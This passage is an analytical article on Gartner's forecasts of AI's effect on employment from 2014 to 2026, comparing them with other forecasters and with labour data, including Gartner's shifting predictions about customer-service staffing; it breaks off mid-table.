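# Gartner's forecasts of AI's effects on jobs

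## The 2017 forecast: 2.3 million jobs created and 1.8 million eliminated

In October 2017 Gartner, an American research and advisory company, predicted that artificial intelligence (AI) would create 2.3 million jobs in 2020 and eliminate 1.8 million. It expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created through the end of 2019, with the balance turning positive in 2020. Newspapers and trade sites on several continents repeated the numbers. Gartner has since issued many more forecasts about AI and employment, the newest in November 2026. Because the target year of the 2017 forecast is long past, it is a natural starting point for judging how far such forecasts can be trusted.

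Gartner sells research and advice to organisations that use technology and to the companies that sell it to them. Gartner's *2025 Annual Report* lists revenue of $6.5 billion for that year. About $5.1 billion came from its Insights segment, which is mostly subscriptions to its research and to the analysts who write it. About 13,300 enterprises subscribed. Conferences brought in $645 million and consulting $552 million. Technology vendors accounted for a little under a quarter of the value of Gartner's contracts, according to its report to shareholders for 2024.

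Gartner analysts announce predictions like the 2017 one at Symposium/ITxpo, the company's conference for IT executives. A press release explains the prediction in a paragraph or two, and paying clients get the full report. Outsiders see very little of that report. For example, the public page for *AI Won't Cause a Jobs Apocalypse, but It Will Unleash Job Chaos*, by Poitevin, Lovelock and colleagues (2025), has only a three-sentence summary, the analysts' names and a notice that Gartner's publications are opinions and should not be taken as statements of fact. In *Gartner's Top Strategic Predictions for 2024 and Beyond*, McCartney (2023) advised executives to treat the predictions as planning assumptions and to watch for early signs that one was becoming more or less likely. That is a sensible way to use a rough number, but the advice seldom appears alongside the headline.

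Gartner stresses its independence. Its *Independence and Objectivity* states that the firm neither sells nor installs technology, that analysts may not own stock in companies they cover, and that the "vast majority" of revenue comes from users of technology. In its published answers about its ombuds office, which investigates complaints, Gartner adds that vendors cannot buy coverage and that other analysts review every piece before publication. These rules guard against favouring one vendor over another, but they do less about Gartner's own financial interest in AI, which bears on any forecast of the technology's effects. The 2025 report describes AI as a "long-term growth runway" for Gartner because executives will need guidance through the changes for years. This gives Gartner some reason to call AI momentous and some reason to reassure the executives who are buying it. There is no public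 evidence that either motive shaped the 2017 numbers.

### The figures year by year

Net jobs are the jobs AI creates minus the jobs it eliminates, so the net figure can be small even when many jobs are created and eliminated. Both counts are meant to include only jobs attributable to AI, not those gained or lost because of a recession, a reorganisation or some other technology.

Gartner published its figures in three releases in 2017. The press release of 3 October gave figures only for 2020, the release of 7 November added figures for 2018, and the release of 13 December extended the forecast to 2025.

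| Year | Jobs created | Jobs eliminated | Net jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 768,000 | 943,000 | −175,000 |
| 2020 | 2.3 million | 1.8 million | +500,000 |
| 2025 | not stated | not stated | +2 million |

For 2019, Gartner said only that job losses from AI would still exceed gains. In its forecast, 2020 is therefore the first year in which AI creates more jobs than it eliminates.

Journalists disagreed about what period the 2020 figures covered. Datamation and ITPro's *Gartner* treated them as totals for the single year 2020. *AI Will Create 2.3 Million Jobs by 2020* (Ferguson, 2017) treated them as cumulative totals "between now and 2020", and HR Dive likewise wrote that AI "will have created" the jobs. The Hindu dated the 1.8 million losses to 2019. Gartner contributed to the confusion by using "By 2020" in the headline of its December release and "in 2020" in the line beneath.

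The 2018 figures show that the 2.3 million and 1.8 million are forecasts for 2020 alone. In November Gartner wrote that 943,000 jobs would be eliminated in 2018. If 1.8 million were a running total, at most 857,000 losses would remain for 2019 and 2020 together, so yearly losses would have to fall by more than half just as companies were adopting AI on a large scale. If the forecasts are annual, losses roughly double between 2018 and 2020 and gains triple, which is more plausible. This reading also fits Gartner's October release, which said that job creation in 2020 would be enough to overcome the earlier deficit. A surplus of 500,000 would cover the net loss of 175,000 in 2018 and leave 325,000 to offset any net loss in 2019.

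The 2025 figure is less clear. Gartner wrote of net job creation "reaching" two million in 2025, which sounds like a yearly rate but could be a total since 2020. Ferguson took it to mean that AI would not create as many jobs as it eliminated until 2025, which is wrong on either reading.

### Winners, losers and the argument

Gartner expected the effects to vary widely by industry. Manufacturing would suffer most through 2019, while demand for workers in healthcare, education and the public sector would keep growing. In October it said that healthcare and education would never see a net loss of jobs. In retail, it expected AI to disrupt cashiers' work, but thought that attempts to replace sales associates would fail through 2022 because many customers still wanted to talk to someone who knew the goods.

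The three releases are less clear about skills. In November Gartner said that moderately skilled occupations, the kind people learn on the job, would be worst affected. In December it said that AI would eliminate millions of "middle- and low-level positions" and create millions of highly skilled and managerial ones, along with some entry-level and low-skilled ones. Gartner therefore forecast both losses and gains in low-skilled work, but gave no numbers to show which would be larger.

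Svetlana Sicular, a Gartner research vice president, gave two reasons for the optimism. The first was that many important innovations had brought temporary job loss, then recovery, then a transformation of business, and AI would probably do the same. The second was that the gloomier forecasters were confusing AI with automation. Sicular expected the greatest benefit to come from augmentation, in which a person and an AI system each do the part they are better at, so the worker becomes more productive and keeps the job.

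Neither argument yields an estimate of how many jobs AI will create or eliminate. Even if the historical pattern holds, recovery could take two years or thirty, and a forecast that job gains will overtake losses in 2020 depends on how long it takes. Augmentation explains why an existing job might survive, but not why an employer would add a new one. When each worker gets more done, the employer needs more workers only if demand for the product rises by more than productivity does.

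In 2018, the rival analyst firm Horses for Sources criticized this gap in *Gartner fails spectacularly with its 180 degree flip*, which went through the December release line by line and asked where the hiring would come from. Gartner expected retailers to spend some of the savings from cutting routine jobs on training sales staff; Horses for Sources replied that this implied fewer employees, not more. It also pointed out that Gartner had labelled its forecast "The Impact of AI Automation on Jobs" while telling others not to confuse AI with automation. The firm clearly enjoyed criticizing a competitor, and it overreached when it complained that Gartner had no example of new work. The November release had said that AI could make medical diagnosis cheaper, so that more people would seek it, and that an online clothes shop that used AI to narrow down its stock had created 65 data scientist positions.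 But 65 positions are far fewer than 2.3 million, and Horses for Sources was right that Gartner had not shown how higher productivity would lead to more hiring.

### The missing method

Digital Journal's *Automation is not eating jobs, states Gartner* noted at the time that Gartner had not explained how it arrived at its figures. The three 2017 releases contain no model, list of occupations or range of uncertainty. They refer readers to client reports, chiefly *Predicts 2018: AI and the Future of Work*. If Gartner explained its reasoning anywhere, it was in those reports.

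The forecast cannot have been based on the survey that Verdict named as its source when covering Gartner's Barcelona conference in November 2018. Gartner (2018) dated that survey to the first quarter of 2018, months after it had issued the forecast. The survey covered 4,019 consumers in the UK and the US. Among employees whose employers had adopted AI, 16% had seen job reductions, and 26% of respondents reported increases after adoption. Gartner presented this as a sign that AI eliminates fewer jobs than people fear, and the results are mildly encouraging on that point. But they give only the share of employees who noticed a change at work in two rich countries, not the number of jobs created or eliminated worldwide. The 2018 release also does not explain the forecasting method.

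### "One in three jobs" by 2025

In October 2014, three years before the 2.3 million figure, Peter Sondergaard, then Gartner's head of research, told the Symposium audience that one in three jobs would be "converted to software, robots and smart machines by 2025" (Barajas, 2014, *Smart robots will take over a third of jobs by 2025*). He added that new digital businesses need less labour. But it was also Sondergaard who announced at the 2017 Symposium that AI would be "a net job creator starting in 2020" (quoted by EM360Tech).

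"Converted" could mean either that a machine takes the job and the position disappears, or that software takes over many of the tasks while a person keeps the job in a changed form. Computerworld took Gartner to mean that robots and drones would replace a third of all workers, and remarked that the company was being provocative, as it usually was at the start of its big conference. Sondergaard's colleague Andrea Di Maio seems to have had losses in mind too. In a passage quoted in Reason's *Robots To Steal One-In-Three Human Jobs by 2025*, he asked how many jobs would be "destroyed". Gartner's own October 2014 release on the keynote did not include the one-in-three figure. It predicted instead that by 2018 digital businesses would need 50% fewer business process workers, and that "digital jobs" would rise by 500%.

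If the prediction meant a third fewer people in work, it was wrong. US employers had about 139 million people on nonfarm payrolls in 2014 and about 158 million in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and world employment also grew. Machines could still have taken a third of the old jobs while the economy created even more new ones, but Gartner's later figures make that very hard to believe. *AI set to drive a net increase in jobs by 2030* (Gibson, 2026) reports Gartner's projection that between 0.4% and 1.8% of workers will lose a job directly to AI by 2030, and that just over 20%, or 435.5 million people, will have to adapt to changed work. By these figures, the prediction was too high even if "converted" meant only that jobs would change, and even with five extra years allowed.

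Horses for Sources called the change from the 2014 prediction to the 2017 one a 180-degree flip. In principle both could be true, because the first concerned jobs lost or changed and the second a net balance. But their sizes can't be reconciled, at least if "converted" meant eliminated. The 435.5 million figure implies a workforce of a little over two billion. A third of that is about 700 million jobs, or more than 60 million a year over eleven years. In 2017 Gartner expected AI to eliminate 1.8 million jobs in 2020.

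For *The 2014 Survey*, Elon University and the Pew Internet Project asked internet experts in 2014 whether AI and robots would have displaced more jobs than they created by 2025, nearly the same question Gartner took up in 2017. Pew reported that 48% said yes and 52% said no.

### Other forecasters

Forecasts from around the same time differ from Gartner's mostly in what they counted. In April 2017, the research firm Forrester forecast that automation in general would eliminate 24.7 million jobs in the United States and create 14.9 million by 2027, a net loss of 9.8 million. The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2018* asked large employers about their plans and scaled up the answers, estimating that 75 million jobs would be displaced and 133 million new roles would emerge by 2022, a net gain of 58 million. The accountancy firm PwC expected AI and robotics to create 7.2 million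 jobs in the UK and remove 7 million by 2037, according to EM360Tech. PwC's losses average 350,000 a year in a country with about 1% of the world's workers, so Gartner's 1.8 million worldwide is very small by comparison. Part of the reason is that robots and ordinary software account for much of the displacement in the other three forecasts. Two of the three agreed with Gartner that there would be a net gain, but the forecasts counted different things over different periods, so this agreement is not good evidence for Gartner's numbers.

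### Why nobody can check the 2020 figure

No statistical office counts jobs attributable to AI. Payroll surveys record how many people work in an industry, but not why an employer added or cut a job. The predicted net gain of 500,000 jobs was also far too small to detect in employment totals, since it amounts to one job in 4,000 in a workforce of two billion. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' preliminary revision to the US payroll count for March 2025 was larger, at 911,000 jobs.

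The International Labour Organization estimated that, because of the pandemic, world employment in 2020 was 114 million lower than in 2019, a drop more than 200 times the net gain Gartner had predicted. It would be unfair to fault a technology forecast for not predicting a pandemic, but it would also be wrong to count the forecast as a success because the 2020 data don't contradict it, since those data are consistent with almost any small number.

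Layoff counts come a little closer to measuring the losses. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tallies job cuts announced by US employers, found AI cited in 116,175 of them since January 2026, according to HRD's *Companies that made 'too deep' AI cuts warned of costly rehires*. Gartner tracked 1.4 million layoffs in 2025 and judged that less than 1% of them, or fewer than 14,000, were due to productivity gains from AI, according to an article reposted on longform.social. The two counts cover different periods and measure different things. An employer that cuts staff to pay for AI, or because it hopes AI will do more later, can truthfully cite AI without having had any productivity gain. An employer can also cite AI to avoid blaming falling sales.

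Job gains are even harder to count. The clothes shop's 65 data scientists are an easy case, but suppose that better recommendations also bring in more customers and the shop hires warehouse staff to serve them. Those jobs exist because of AI too, like the healthcare jobs that Gartner expected from cheaper diagnosis, but no one at the shop would call them AI jobs. Counting them would require an estimate of how large the shop would have been without AI, and a forecast of net jobs requires that estimate for every employer in the world.

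The 2025 part of the forecast, a net gain of two million jobs by that year, can at least be compared with a later Gartner figure. Gibson reports that Gartner now says AI eliminated 2.2 million jobs and added 1.6 million in 2026, a net loss of 600,000.

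## Forecasts of net job creation from 2023 to 2026

Gartner replaced its 2017 forecast well before 2025. By the summer of 2023, some months after ChatGPT had led company boards to discuss AI, Gartner's analysts were predicting that AI's effect on jobs would be neutral through 2026 and that AI would create more than half a billion net new jobs by 2036. Gartner has since changed the dates several times, and in November 2026 it published a much smaller number.

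### Half a billion jobs and a moving crossover year

Sources give two target years for the half-billion figure, 2033 and 2036, and 2036 appeared first. Marketing by Design's newsletter of 26 July 2023, *Gartner Predictions for AI and Jobs (it's a mixed bag)* (2023), gives 2036 but misprints 500 million as 500,000. FutureCIO's *Unlocking the potential of workforce automation with AI*, from the same year, gives 2036 and the correct number. The 2033 date comes from an article by the journalist Lucas Mearian, which was online by May 2024 and credits "a new Gartner report". By April 2025 Gartner was giving the year as 2036, in Poitevin, den Hamer and McRae's *Adapting Workforce Strategies to Prepare for AI's Impact on Jobs* (2025). Either Gartner moved the target three years earlier and then moved it back, or one of the sources has the wrong date.

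The crossover year, the first year in which AI creates more jobs than it eliminates, has moved more often. Gartner put it at 2020 in its 2017 forecast. In autumn 2025, Gartner gave much the same presentation at conferences in Orlando, Barcelona and Kochi, with a different prediction about jobs each time. In Orlando, Gartner (2025) repeated its forecasts of a neutral effect on jobs through 2026 and half a billion net new jobs by 2036. In Barcelona three weeks later, Gartner (2025) again forecast a neutral effect through 2026 but replaced the 2036 forecast with a crossover by 2028. A week after that, in Kochi, the crossover year was 2027, according to the agency text in IANS's *By 2027, AI will create more jobs than it destroys* (2025) and NDTV's *AI To Create More Jobs Than It Eliminates By 2027* (2025).

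Gartner made two more forecasts in May 2026. Gartner (2026) forecast net job creation in 2028 to 2029 from "autonomous business", its term for companies in which AI agents and other automated systems act with less human direction. Two weeks later, Gartner (2026) forecast net job creation in 2028 from AI in general.

| Date | Gartner's claim | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Neutral to 2026; half a billion net jobs by 2036 | Marketing by Design, FutureCIO |
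| By May 2024 | Over half a billion net jobs by 2033 | Mearian |
| 2 April 2025 | Over half a billion net jobs by 2036 | Poitevin and colleagues |
| 20 October 2025 | Neutral through 2026; over 500 million net jobs by 2036 | Gartner |
| 3 November 2025 | Crossover in 2028–2029 | Poitevin and colleagues |
| 10 November 2025 | Neutral through 2026; crossover by 2028 | Gartner |
| 17 November 2025 | Crossover by 2027 | IANS |
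| 5 May 2026 | Crossover by 2028–2029 for autonomous business | Gartner |
| 19 May 2026 | Crossover in 2028 | Gartner |
| 10 November 2026 | Net gain of 1.7 million jobs by 2030 | Gibson |

A two-year spread is small for a labour forecast, and the Kochi date may be an agency's mistake. It is more awkward for Gartner that its forecast crossover was a little over two years away in October 2017 and still about two years away in May 2026.

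### The forecast of 10 November 2026

Gartner now expects AI to create 10.6 million jobs worldwide by 2030 and eliminate 8.9 million. For 2026 alone, it forecasts 1.6 million jobs gained, 2.2 million lost and 1.3 million deferred, meaning that employers have decided not to create or fill them yet because of AI. According to DIGIT's *AI will create more jobs than it destroys, says Gartner* (2026), Gartner expects such hiring delays to have affected five million people by 2030. It expects that a further 435.5 million workers will have to adapt to changes in their work.

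Gartner broke the forecast down by three groups of industries. *AI to create more jobs than it eliminates by 2030* (Tilo, 2026) also lists these groups. Asset-intensive industries make physical products or deliver services through costly physical infrastructure, and they employ the most people. The figures for the three groups do not add up to the world total, so the fourth row below is the remainder.

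| Industry group | Created (millions) | Eliminated (millions) | Net (millions) | Share of workers losing a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asset-intensive | 6.4 | 6.0 | +0.4 | 0.4% |
| Public sector | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.4% |
| Technology | 1.9 | 0.4 | +1.5 | 1.8% |
| All others | 1.9 | 1.6 | +0.3 | not stated |
| World | 10.6 | 8.9 | +1.7 | about 0.4% |

Gartner forecasts that between 0.4% and 1.8% of workers will lose their jobs to AI. These are the figures for the least and most affected groups, not a margin of error. The margin of error matters a great deal because the forecast net gain is small compared with the numbers of jobs created and lost. If job creation falls 16% short of the forecast, the net gain is zero.

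The technology sector supplies 1.5 million of the 1.7 million net jobs. If the 0.4 million jobs it loses are 1.8% of its workforce, the sector has about 22 million workers, or roughly 1% of the world's total. In all other sectors combined, the forecast is for 8.7 million jobs created and 8.5 million eliminated, which is nearly even. Martins (2026) reports in *Gartner says AI will create more jobs than it destroys* that Helen Poitevin, the Gartner analyst who presented the forecast, said software and services had already passed their crossover.

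Gartner's forecast of a net job loss in the public sector reverses its earlier position on education. In 2017 it said that AI would never cause a net loss of jobs in education. In 2025 Poitevin told the trade site ITPro that she expected more losses than gains in the public sector, "so government and education", and in banking and insurance (*Gartner says AI won't create a 'jobs apocalypse'*).

Gartner's numbers "by 2030" are almost certainly running totals rather than figures for 2030 alone, though the phrase could mean either. The same ambiguity confused readers of the 2017 forecast. Losses of 8.9 million are 0.4% of the roughly 2.1 billion workers implied by Gartner's figures, in line with the shares it gives for job losses "through 2030". If 8.9 million were the losses for 2030 alone, and annual losses rose steadily from 2.2 million in 2026, the total would be about 28 million, or 1.3%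 of workers.

The start of the count is less clear. If it includes 2026, 6.7 million losses and 9 million gains remain for the four years from 2027 to 2030. Yearly losses would have to fall by about a quarter, to 1.7 million, and yearly gains would have to rise by 40%. If the count starts in 2027, which would fit Martins's phrase "in the next four years", yearly losses stay at about 2.2 million and gains rise by two thirds. On either reading, gains first exceed losses in 2028 if each changes by a constant amount every year, so the forecast is consistent with the crossover year Gartner gave in May.

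But average yearly losses do not rise noticeably above their 2026 level on either reading, which is hard to believe. Gartner expects spending on AI agent software to grow from $206.5 billion in 2026 to $376.3 billion in 2027. Only a quarter of US business establishments use AI so far, according to Census Bureau figures in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). For losses to hold steady or fall while adoption spreads this fast, each new wave of adoption would have to eliminate far fewer jobs than the last. That could happen if employers learned, as Gartner's analysts tell them, that AI layoffs do not pay.

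The figures for 2026 also fit badly with Gartner's earlier claims. Losses exceeded gains by 38% in a period that Gartner had said would be neutral. Gartner could fairly call a net loss of 600,000 jobs neutral because it is only 0.03% of the world's workforce, but by that standard a net gain of 1.7 million by 2030 is neutral too, at 0.08%. The net figure for 2026 is also 2.6 million below Gartner's 2017 forecast for 2025.

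The source of the 2.2 million losses is also unclear. Gartner attributed fewer than 14,000 of the layoffs it tracked in 2025 to productivity gains from AI. Its new count probably includes jobs that disappear without an announced layoff, or cuts that employers make in the hope of later gains, though losses may instead have risen more than a hundredfold in a year.

The forecast of half a billion jobs in 2036 is the hardest to reconcile with Gartner's new figures. AI would have to add 83 million net jobs a year for six years to get from 1.7 million in 2030 to 500 million in 2036, whereas the new figures imply about half a million a year between 2027 and 2030. Five hundred million is nearly a quarter of the present workforce. In October 2025 Gartner described the 500 million as jobs "to support new AI initiatives", so the two forecasts may not count quite the same thing, but the definitions would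 have to differ enormously to explain a ratio of nearly 300 to 1.

### Would deferred jobs change the sign?

If deferred jobs count as losses, the forecast net loss for 2026 grows from 0.6 million to 1.9 million jobs, and the forecast net gain of 1.7 million by 2030 becomes a net loss of 3.3 million.

John Lovelock, Gartner's chief of research, objects to counting them that way. "Deferred jobs are not the same as lost jobs," he said, according to Gibson. "They simply aren't created." He has a point, since nobody loses a salary when an employer defers a vacancy. An employer may also defer a position in 2026 and fill it in 2028, in which case subtracting that job from the 2030 total would be a mistake.

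However, AI's net effect on jobs is measured against a world without AI, so a job that an employer would have created but didn't counts as a loss, just like a job it cut. Whether the net effect is positive therefore depends on how many of the five million deferred jobs employers eventually fill. If they never fill about a third of them, there is no net gain. Lovelock's wording suggests that many will stay unfilled.

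At the Orlando and Barcelona conferences in 2025, Gartner's analysts told chief information officers to start transforming their workforces by "restraining new hiring", especially for simple work. Employers who follow that advice reduce employment without adding to Gartner's count of jobs lost.

### The reasons for expecting a net gain

Gartner's best argument is about demand. It explains how higher productivity could lead to more hiring, a step Gartner left out in 2017. Pieter den Hamer, a Gartner analyst whom Mearian interviewed, expected AI to let non-specialists do specialist work, which would cut costs, make products more widely available and so help the economy grow. Fortune (2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, reaches a similar conclusion from the Jevons paradox: when steam engines became more efficient in the nineteenth century, demand for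 coal rose.

Whether the Jevons paradox implies more jobs depends on whether AI makes human work cheaper or replaces it. If AI lets an accountant do twice as much, accountants' work becomes cheaper, and clients may want more than twice as much of it, in which case firms hire. If AI does the accounts alone, AI's work becomes cheaper instead, and the paradox gives a reason to expect more use of AI but not more accountants. Den Hamer allowed for something like this. He thought employers would probably reduce headcount over time in jobs that consist largely of producing text, images or code, unless demand grew, and his forecast of growth assumed "more or less stable other economic conditions".

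Poitevin relies more on history. She told ITPro that employers who expect to cut roles in one place consistently end up adding them in another, and that decades of automation show the same pattern, which she called "kind of mathematical". The pattern is real enough, but it depended on people being better than machines at the new work. Gartner answers that there will be new forms of work "that AI cannot absorb", which may be true but comes close to assuming the conclusion.

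Poitevin also cites demographic decline and consumers' preference for dealing with a human when the stakes are high. These are reasons to think people will still find work, but not that AI will create that work. If a hospital cannot find nurses because the population is ageing, AI did not cause the vacancies, and a customer's wish to speak to a person preserves an existing job.

In the third quarter of 2025, Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue that were piloting or using AI agents or other automation. About 80% reported workforce reductions, and the rate was nearly the same for companies with high returns and those with poor ones. Poitevin concluded that layoffs free up money but do not produce a return. The survey is weak evidence for net job creation because most of the companies were cutting jobs and it doesn't show that the successful ones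 hired anyone.

Gartner's planning scenarios are less one-sided than its headlines. In November 2025, Gartner (2025) described four ways people and AI might share work, two of which need fewer workers, and Poitevin said all four would occur. The net effect on jobs depends on how common each is, but Gartner gave no proportions.

### Three other forecasts

Gartner's forecast is easier to judge beside three others. The World Economic Forum published its *Future of Jobs Report 2025* in January 2025. Joseph Briggs, an economist at the bank Goldman Sachs, updated his estimate in October 2026, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, gave his warning in May 2025.

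| Forecaster | What it counts | Where and when | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | Jobs created and eliminated because of AI | World, by 2030 | 10.6 million created, 8.9 million eliminated |
| World Economic Forum | Jobs created and displaced for any major reason, including demography and the green transition | World, 2025–2030 | 170 million created, 92 million displaced |
| Goldman Sachs | Workers displaced by AI, including those who find other jobs | US and other developed economies, about a decade | Up to 9% of workers |
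| Amodei | Entry-level white-collar jobs eliminated; unemployment | US, one to five years from May 2025 | Up to half of those jobs; unemployment of 10–20% |

The Forum's totals are far larger than Gartner's because they also count jobs affected by causes other than AI. For AI and information processing alone, the Forum expected 11 million jobs to be created and 9 million displaced, almost exactly Gartner's figures. This is the best outside support for Gartner's forecast, but the Forum based its estimate on employers' stated plans and published it almost two years before Gartner's forecast.

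Goldman expects much larger job losses than Gartner does. In June 2026 Briggs put the 9% at 15 million American workers over a decade, more than Gartner expects the whole world to lose by 2030. The gap is partly due to Goldman's longer period and partly to its assumption that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15%. Briggs also expects slower hiring to reduce employment by another 3%, which Gartner would count as deferred jobs. His estimate is not very stable either. In August 2025 he and a colleague used the same productivity assumption but put displacement at 6% to 7%, within a range of 3% to 14%.

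The more important disagreement is about timing. Briggs found that the share of Americans in routine jobs dropped in recessions and held steady while the economy grew. Across 25 occupations that earlier technologies disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. If AI follows this pattern, the number of jobs lost by 2030 will depend heavily on whether a recession comes first, which a single global total like Gartner's can't show.

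Amodei's warning was about what could happen, and he did not publish a model to support it. He has since sounded more like Slok. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes *Fortune*'s account, in which he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10% of the job". Gartner's human resources analysts share some of his original concern. Kaelyn Lowmaster said in May 2026 that AI would create more jobs than it eliminated but would "break down millions of careers", and Gartner noted that automation of entry-level roles was leaving junior staff with fewer chances to learn.

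### Layoffs and payrolls in late 2026

On 1 December 2026 Goldman Sachs published a count of 208,000 US corporate layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. It also estimated that construction jobs exposed to data centres had risen by 319,000 since 2022 relative to the general trend in construction. The difference between the two figures, 111,000, is not a reliable measure of net job gains. As Lichtenberg points out, the first figure leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, and the second is an estimate of work that ends when the buildings are finished.

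Goldman's modelling, which gets closer to a net figure, put AI's net drag as of June at about 11,000 jobs a month in the US industries that AI affects. For a rough comparison, Gartner's worldwide numbers can be scaled to the United States, which has about 7.5% of the workers in Gartner's total. That share of the 600,000 net jobs lost in 2026 is fewer than 4,000 a month, or about 12,000 with deferred jobs included. The close match is partly luck, since American companies have probably adopted AI faster than the world average and Goldman's estimate covers only some industries. Still, Gartner's figures look more like Goldman's when deferred jobs are included.

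Payroll and unemployment data also suggest that AI's effects are more likely to appear in hiring than in layoffs. US employers laid off 1.6 million people in September for all reasons, or 1% of payrolls, a historically low rate. In early November the four-week average of new unemployment claims was 195,000, the lowest in the history of the series, according to Lichtenberg. Hiring was sluggish, at 3.4% of payrolls. Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. None of these figures isolates AI's effect, but they are consistent with employers deferring jobs more than cutting them. They are also far from the unemployment that Amodei warned of, although his five-year timeframe runs until 2030.

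Announced job cuts that employers blamed on AI have also fallen, from 38,579 in May 2026 (about 40% of all cuts announced that month) to 1,265 in October, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Goldman nevertheless finds that sectors with higher AI adoption have weaker payroll growth outside manufacturing and higher unemployment. In August it described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*).

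Technology is one of those industries, and young technology workers now have a higher unemployment rate than technology workers overall. According to Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, a study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab estimated that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. These data are American and Gartner's forecast is global, so both can be right. But Gartner expects almost 90% of its net gain to come from the technology sector, which in the United States is one of the few where economists can already see AI holding employment down.

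## Customer service: from replacing staff to rehiring them

Forecasts about one occupation are easier to check than forecasts of how many jobs AI will create worldwide, because statistical offices count the workers in each occupation. Since 2022 Gartner has made several forecasts about customer service representatives. It first predicted savings and smaller staffs, but more recently has predicted that many companies will rehire after cutting too many jobs.

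| Published | Forecast | Due | What Gartner is counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Conversational AI cuts contact-centre labour costs by $80 billion | 2026 | Dollars |
| August 2023 | Generative AI cuts the number of service representatives by 20–30% | 2026 | Representatives |
| March 2025 | AI agents resolve 80% of common issues and cut operating costs by 30% | 2029 | Customers' issues and costs |
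| June 2025 | Half of organisations expecting large staff cuts abandon them | 2027 | Organisations with plans |
| September 2025 | No Fortune 500 company has fully eliminated human service | 2028 | Large US companies |
| January 2026 | Generative AI costs more than $3 per resolved case | 2030 | Dollars |
| February 2026 | Half of companies that attributed cuts to AI rehire under other job titles | 2027 | Companies that made cuts |
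| September and October 2026 | Employers rehire 30% of the employees they replaced with AI | 2029 | Employees in all occupations |

### Savings first

Three months before the release of ChatGPT, Gartner (2022) predicted that chatbots and voicebots would save contact centres $80 billion in labour costs in 2026. It estimated that the world had 17 million contact-centre representatives and that AI would automate one interaction in ten by 2026, up from 1.6%.

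The saving works out at about $4,700 per representative. Even if all 17 million earned the American average for the job, about $43,500 in 2023, $80 billion would be 11% of their wages, and many earn far less. Automating one interaction in ten therefore can't account for the whole sum. Gartner also expected software to record customers' names and reasons for calling before a person picked up, which it thought could save up to a third of the time on a call. Much of the $80 billion would have to come from this time saving. Official statistics don't measure such savings, so this forecast, like the one from 2017, will probably never be confirmed or refuted.

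A year later, Gartner's *Customer Service and Support Leaders Should Assess Generative AI Technology Options* (2023) predicted that generative AI would reduce the number of representatives by 20% to 30% by 2026 and create some new jobs to support the technology. Uma Challa, the analyst presenting it, thought this was the moderate view. Challa said that the "hype around workforce reduction needs to be quelled", because AI could not handle complex cases and would take months or years to install. But 20% to 30% of 17 million representatives is 3.4 to 5.1 million jobs, well above the 2.2 million that Gartner now counts as lost to AI in 2026 across all occupations.

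In March 2025, Gartner (2025) forecast that AI agents, which can cancel a customer's membership as well as explain how to cancel it, would resolve 80% of common issues without human help by 2029 and lower operating costs by 30%. The forecast included no figure for jobs, so the "millions" in the headline of Allwork.Space's *AI Set To Replace Millions Of Customer Service Jobs By 2029* (2025) did not come from it.

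Inferring job losses from this forecast was a leap, though an understandable one. Gartner had said in 2022 that labour could account for up to 95% of a contact centre's costs, and cutting such a budget by 30% is difficult without employing fewer people. But common issues are often quick to resolve, so 80% of them may be much less than 80% of the work. Gartner also expected customers to use their own AI agents to make requests and negotiate, which would give service teams more work.

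### Then a change of direction

In June, Gartner (2025) predicted that half the organisations expecting to cut their service workforce significantly would abandon those plans by 2027. In September, Gartner (2025) added that none of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, would have fully eliminated human customer service by 2028.

Fisher (2025), in *AI Won't Kill the Customer Service Agent*, points out that if half of these organisations drop their plans, the other half go ahead. He also finds it hard to imagine AI handling 80% of routine inquiries without job losses. Gartner analyst Kathy Ross more or less agreed in September, saying, "We expect fewer human agents, but not completely agentless organizations." (The industry calls its human representatives agents.) The forecasts don't contradict each other, but they give an executive very different impressions of how many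 people to employ.

Gartner also gave different advice to different customers. Between the June and September releases, it published a report for technology vendors by Fernandez (2025), in *Market Trend*, whose full title describes AI as driving "Contact Center Agent Reductions". It advised vendors to stand out by clearly quantifying the savings. Three weeks later, Gartner offered service leaders a report titled *Agentless Customer Service Should Not Be Your Goal*. Each piece of advice may suit its readers, but Gartner was helping vendors sell the same staff reductions that it was warning their customers about.

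By January 2026 Gartner had doubts about the savings too. Gartner (2026) predicted that generative AI would cost more than $3 per resolved case by 2030, more than many offshore representatives cost. It expected data centres to become more expensive, AI vendors to stop subsidising their prices and harder cases to use more computing. This is hard to reconcile with the forecast 30% fall in operating costs by 2029, unless most of the savings disappear within a year. In March, Gartner (2026) forecast that over half of customer service organisations would double their technology spending by 2028 without an equivalent reduction in staff. Its analyst Emily Potosky said employers were "cutting agents to fund AI".

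The first rehiring forecast came in February, when Gartner (2026) predicted that half of the companies that had attributed staff cuts to AI would hire people for similar work, under different job titles, by 2027. Gartner expected companies to run into the limits of AI while customers' expectations rose. But Ross also said that broader economic conditions had influenced most of the recent cuts. If so, some companies will rehire because business picks up, and the forecast could come true even if AI works as well as they had hoped.

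The second forecast covers employees in every occupation. In September, Gartner (2026) predicted that 30% of those laid off because AI replaced them "will need to be rehired" by 2029, often at a significantly higher cost. In late October, Gartner (2026) changed this to "will be rehired". The 30% is a share of people and February's 50% is a share of companies, so the lower figure doesn't show that Gartner had become more cautious. If every company that made cuts rehired 5% of the people it laid off, 100% of the companies would have rehired but only 5% of the people would have their jobs back.

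### What service leaders told Gartner

Gartner's evidence for the change of direction comes mainly from two surveys of people who run customer service departments.

| Fieldwork | Leaders surveyed | What they reported | Share | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
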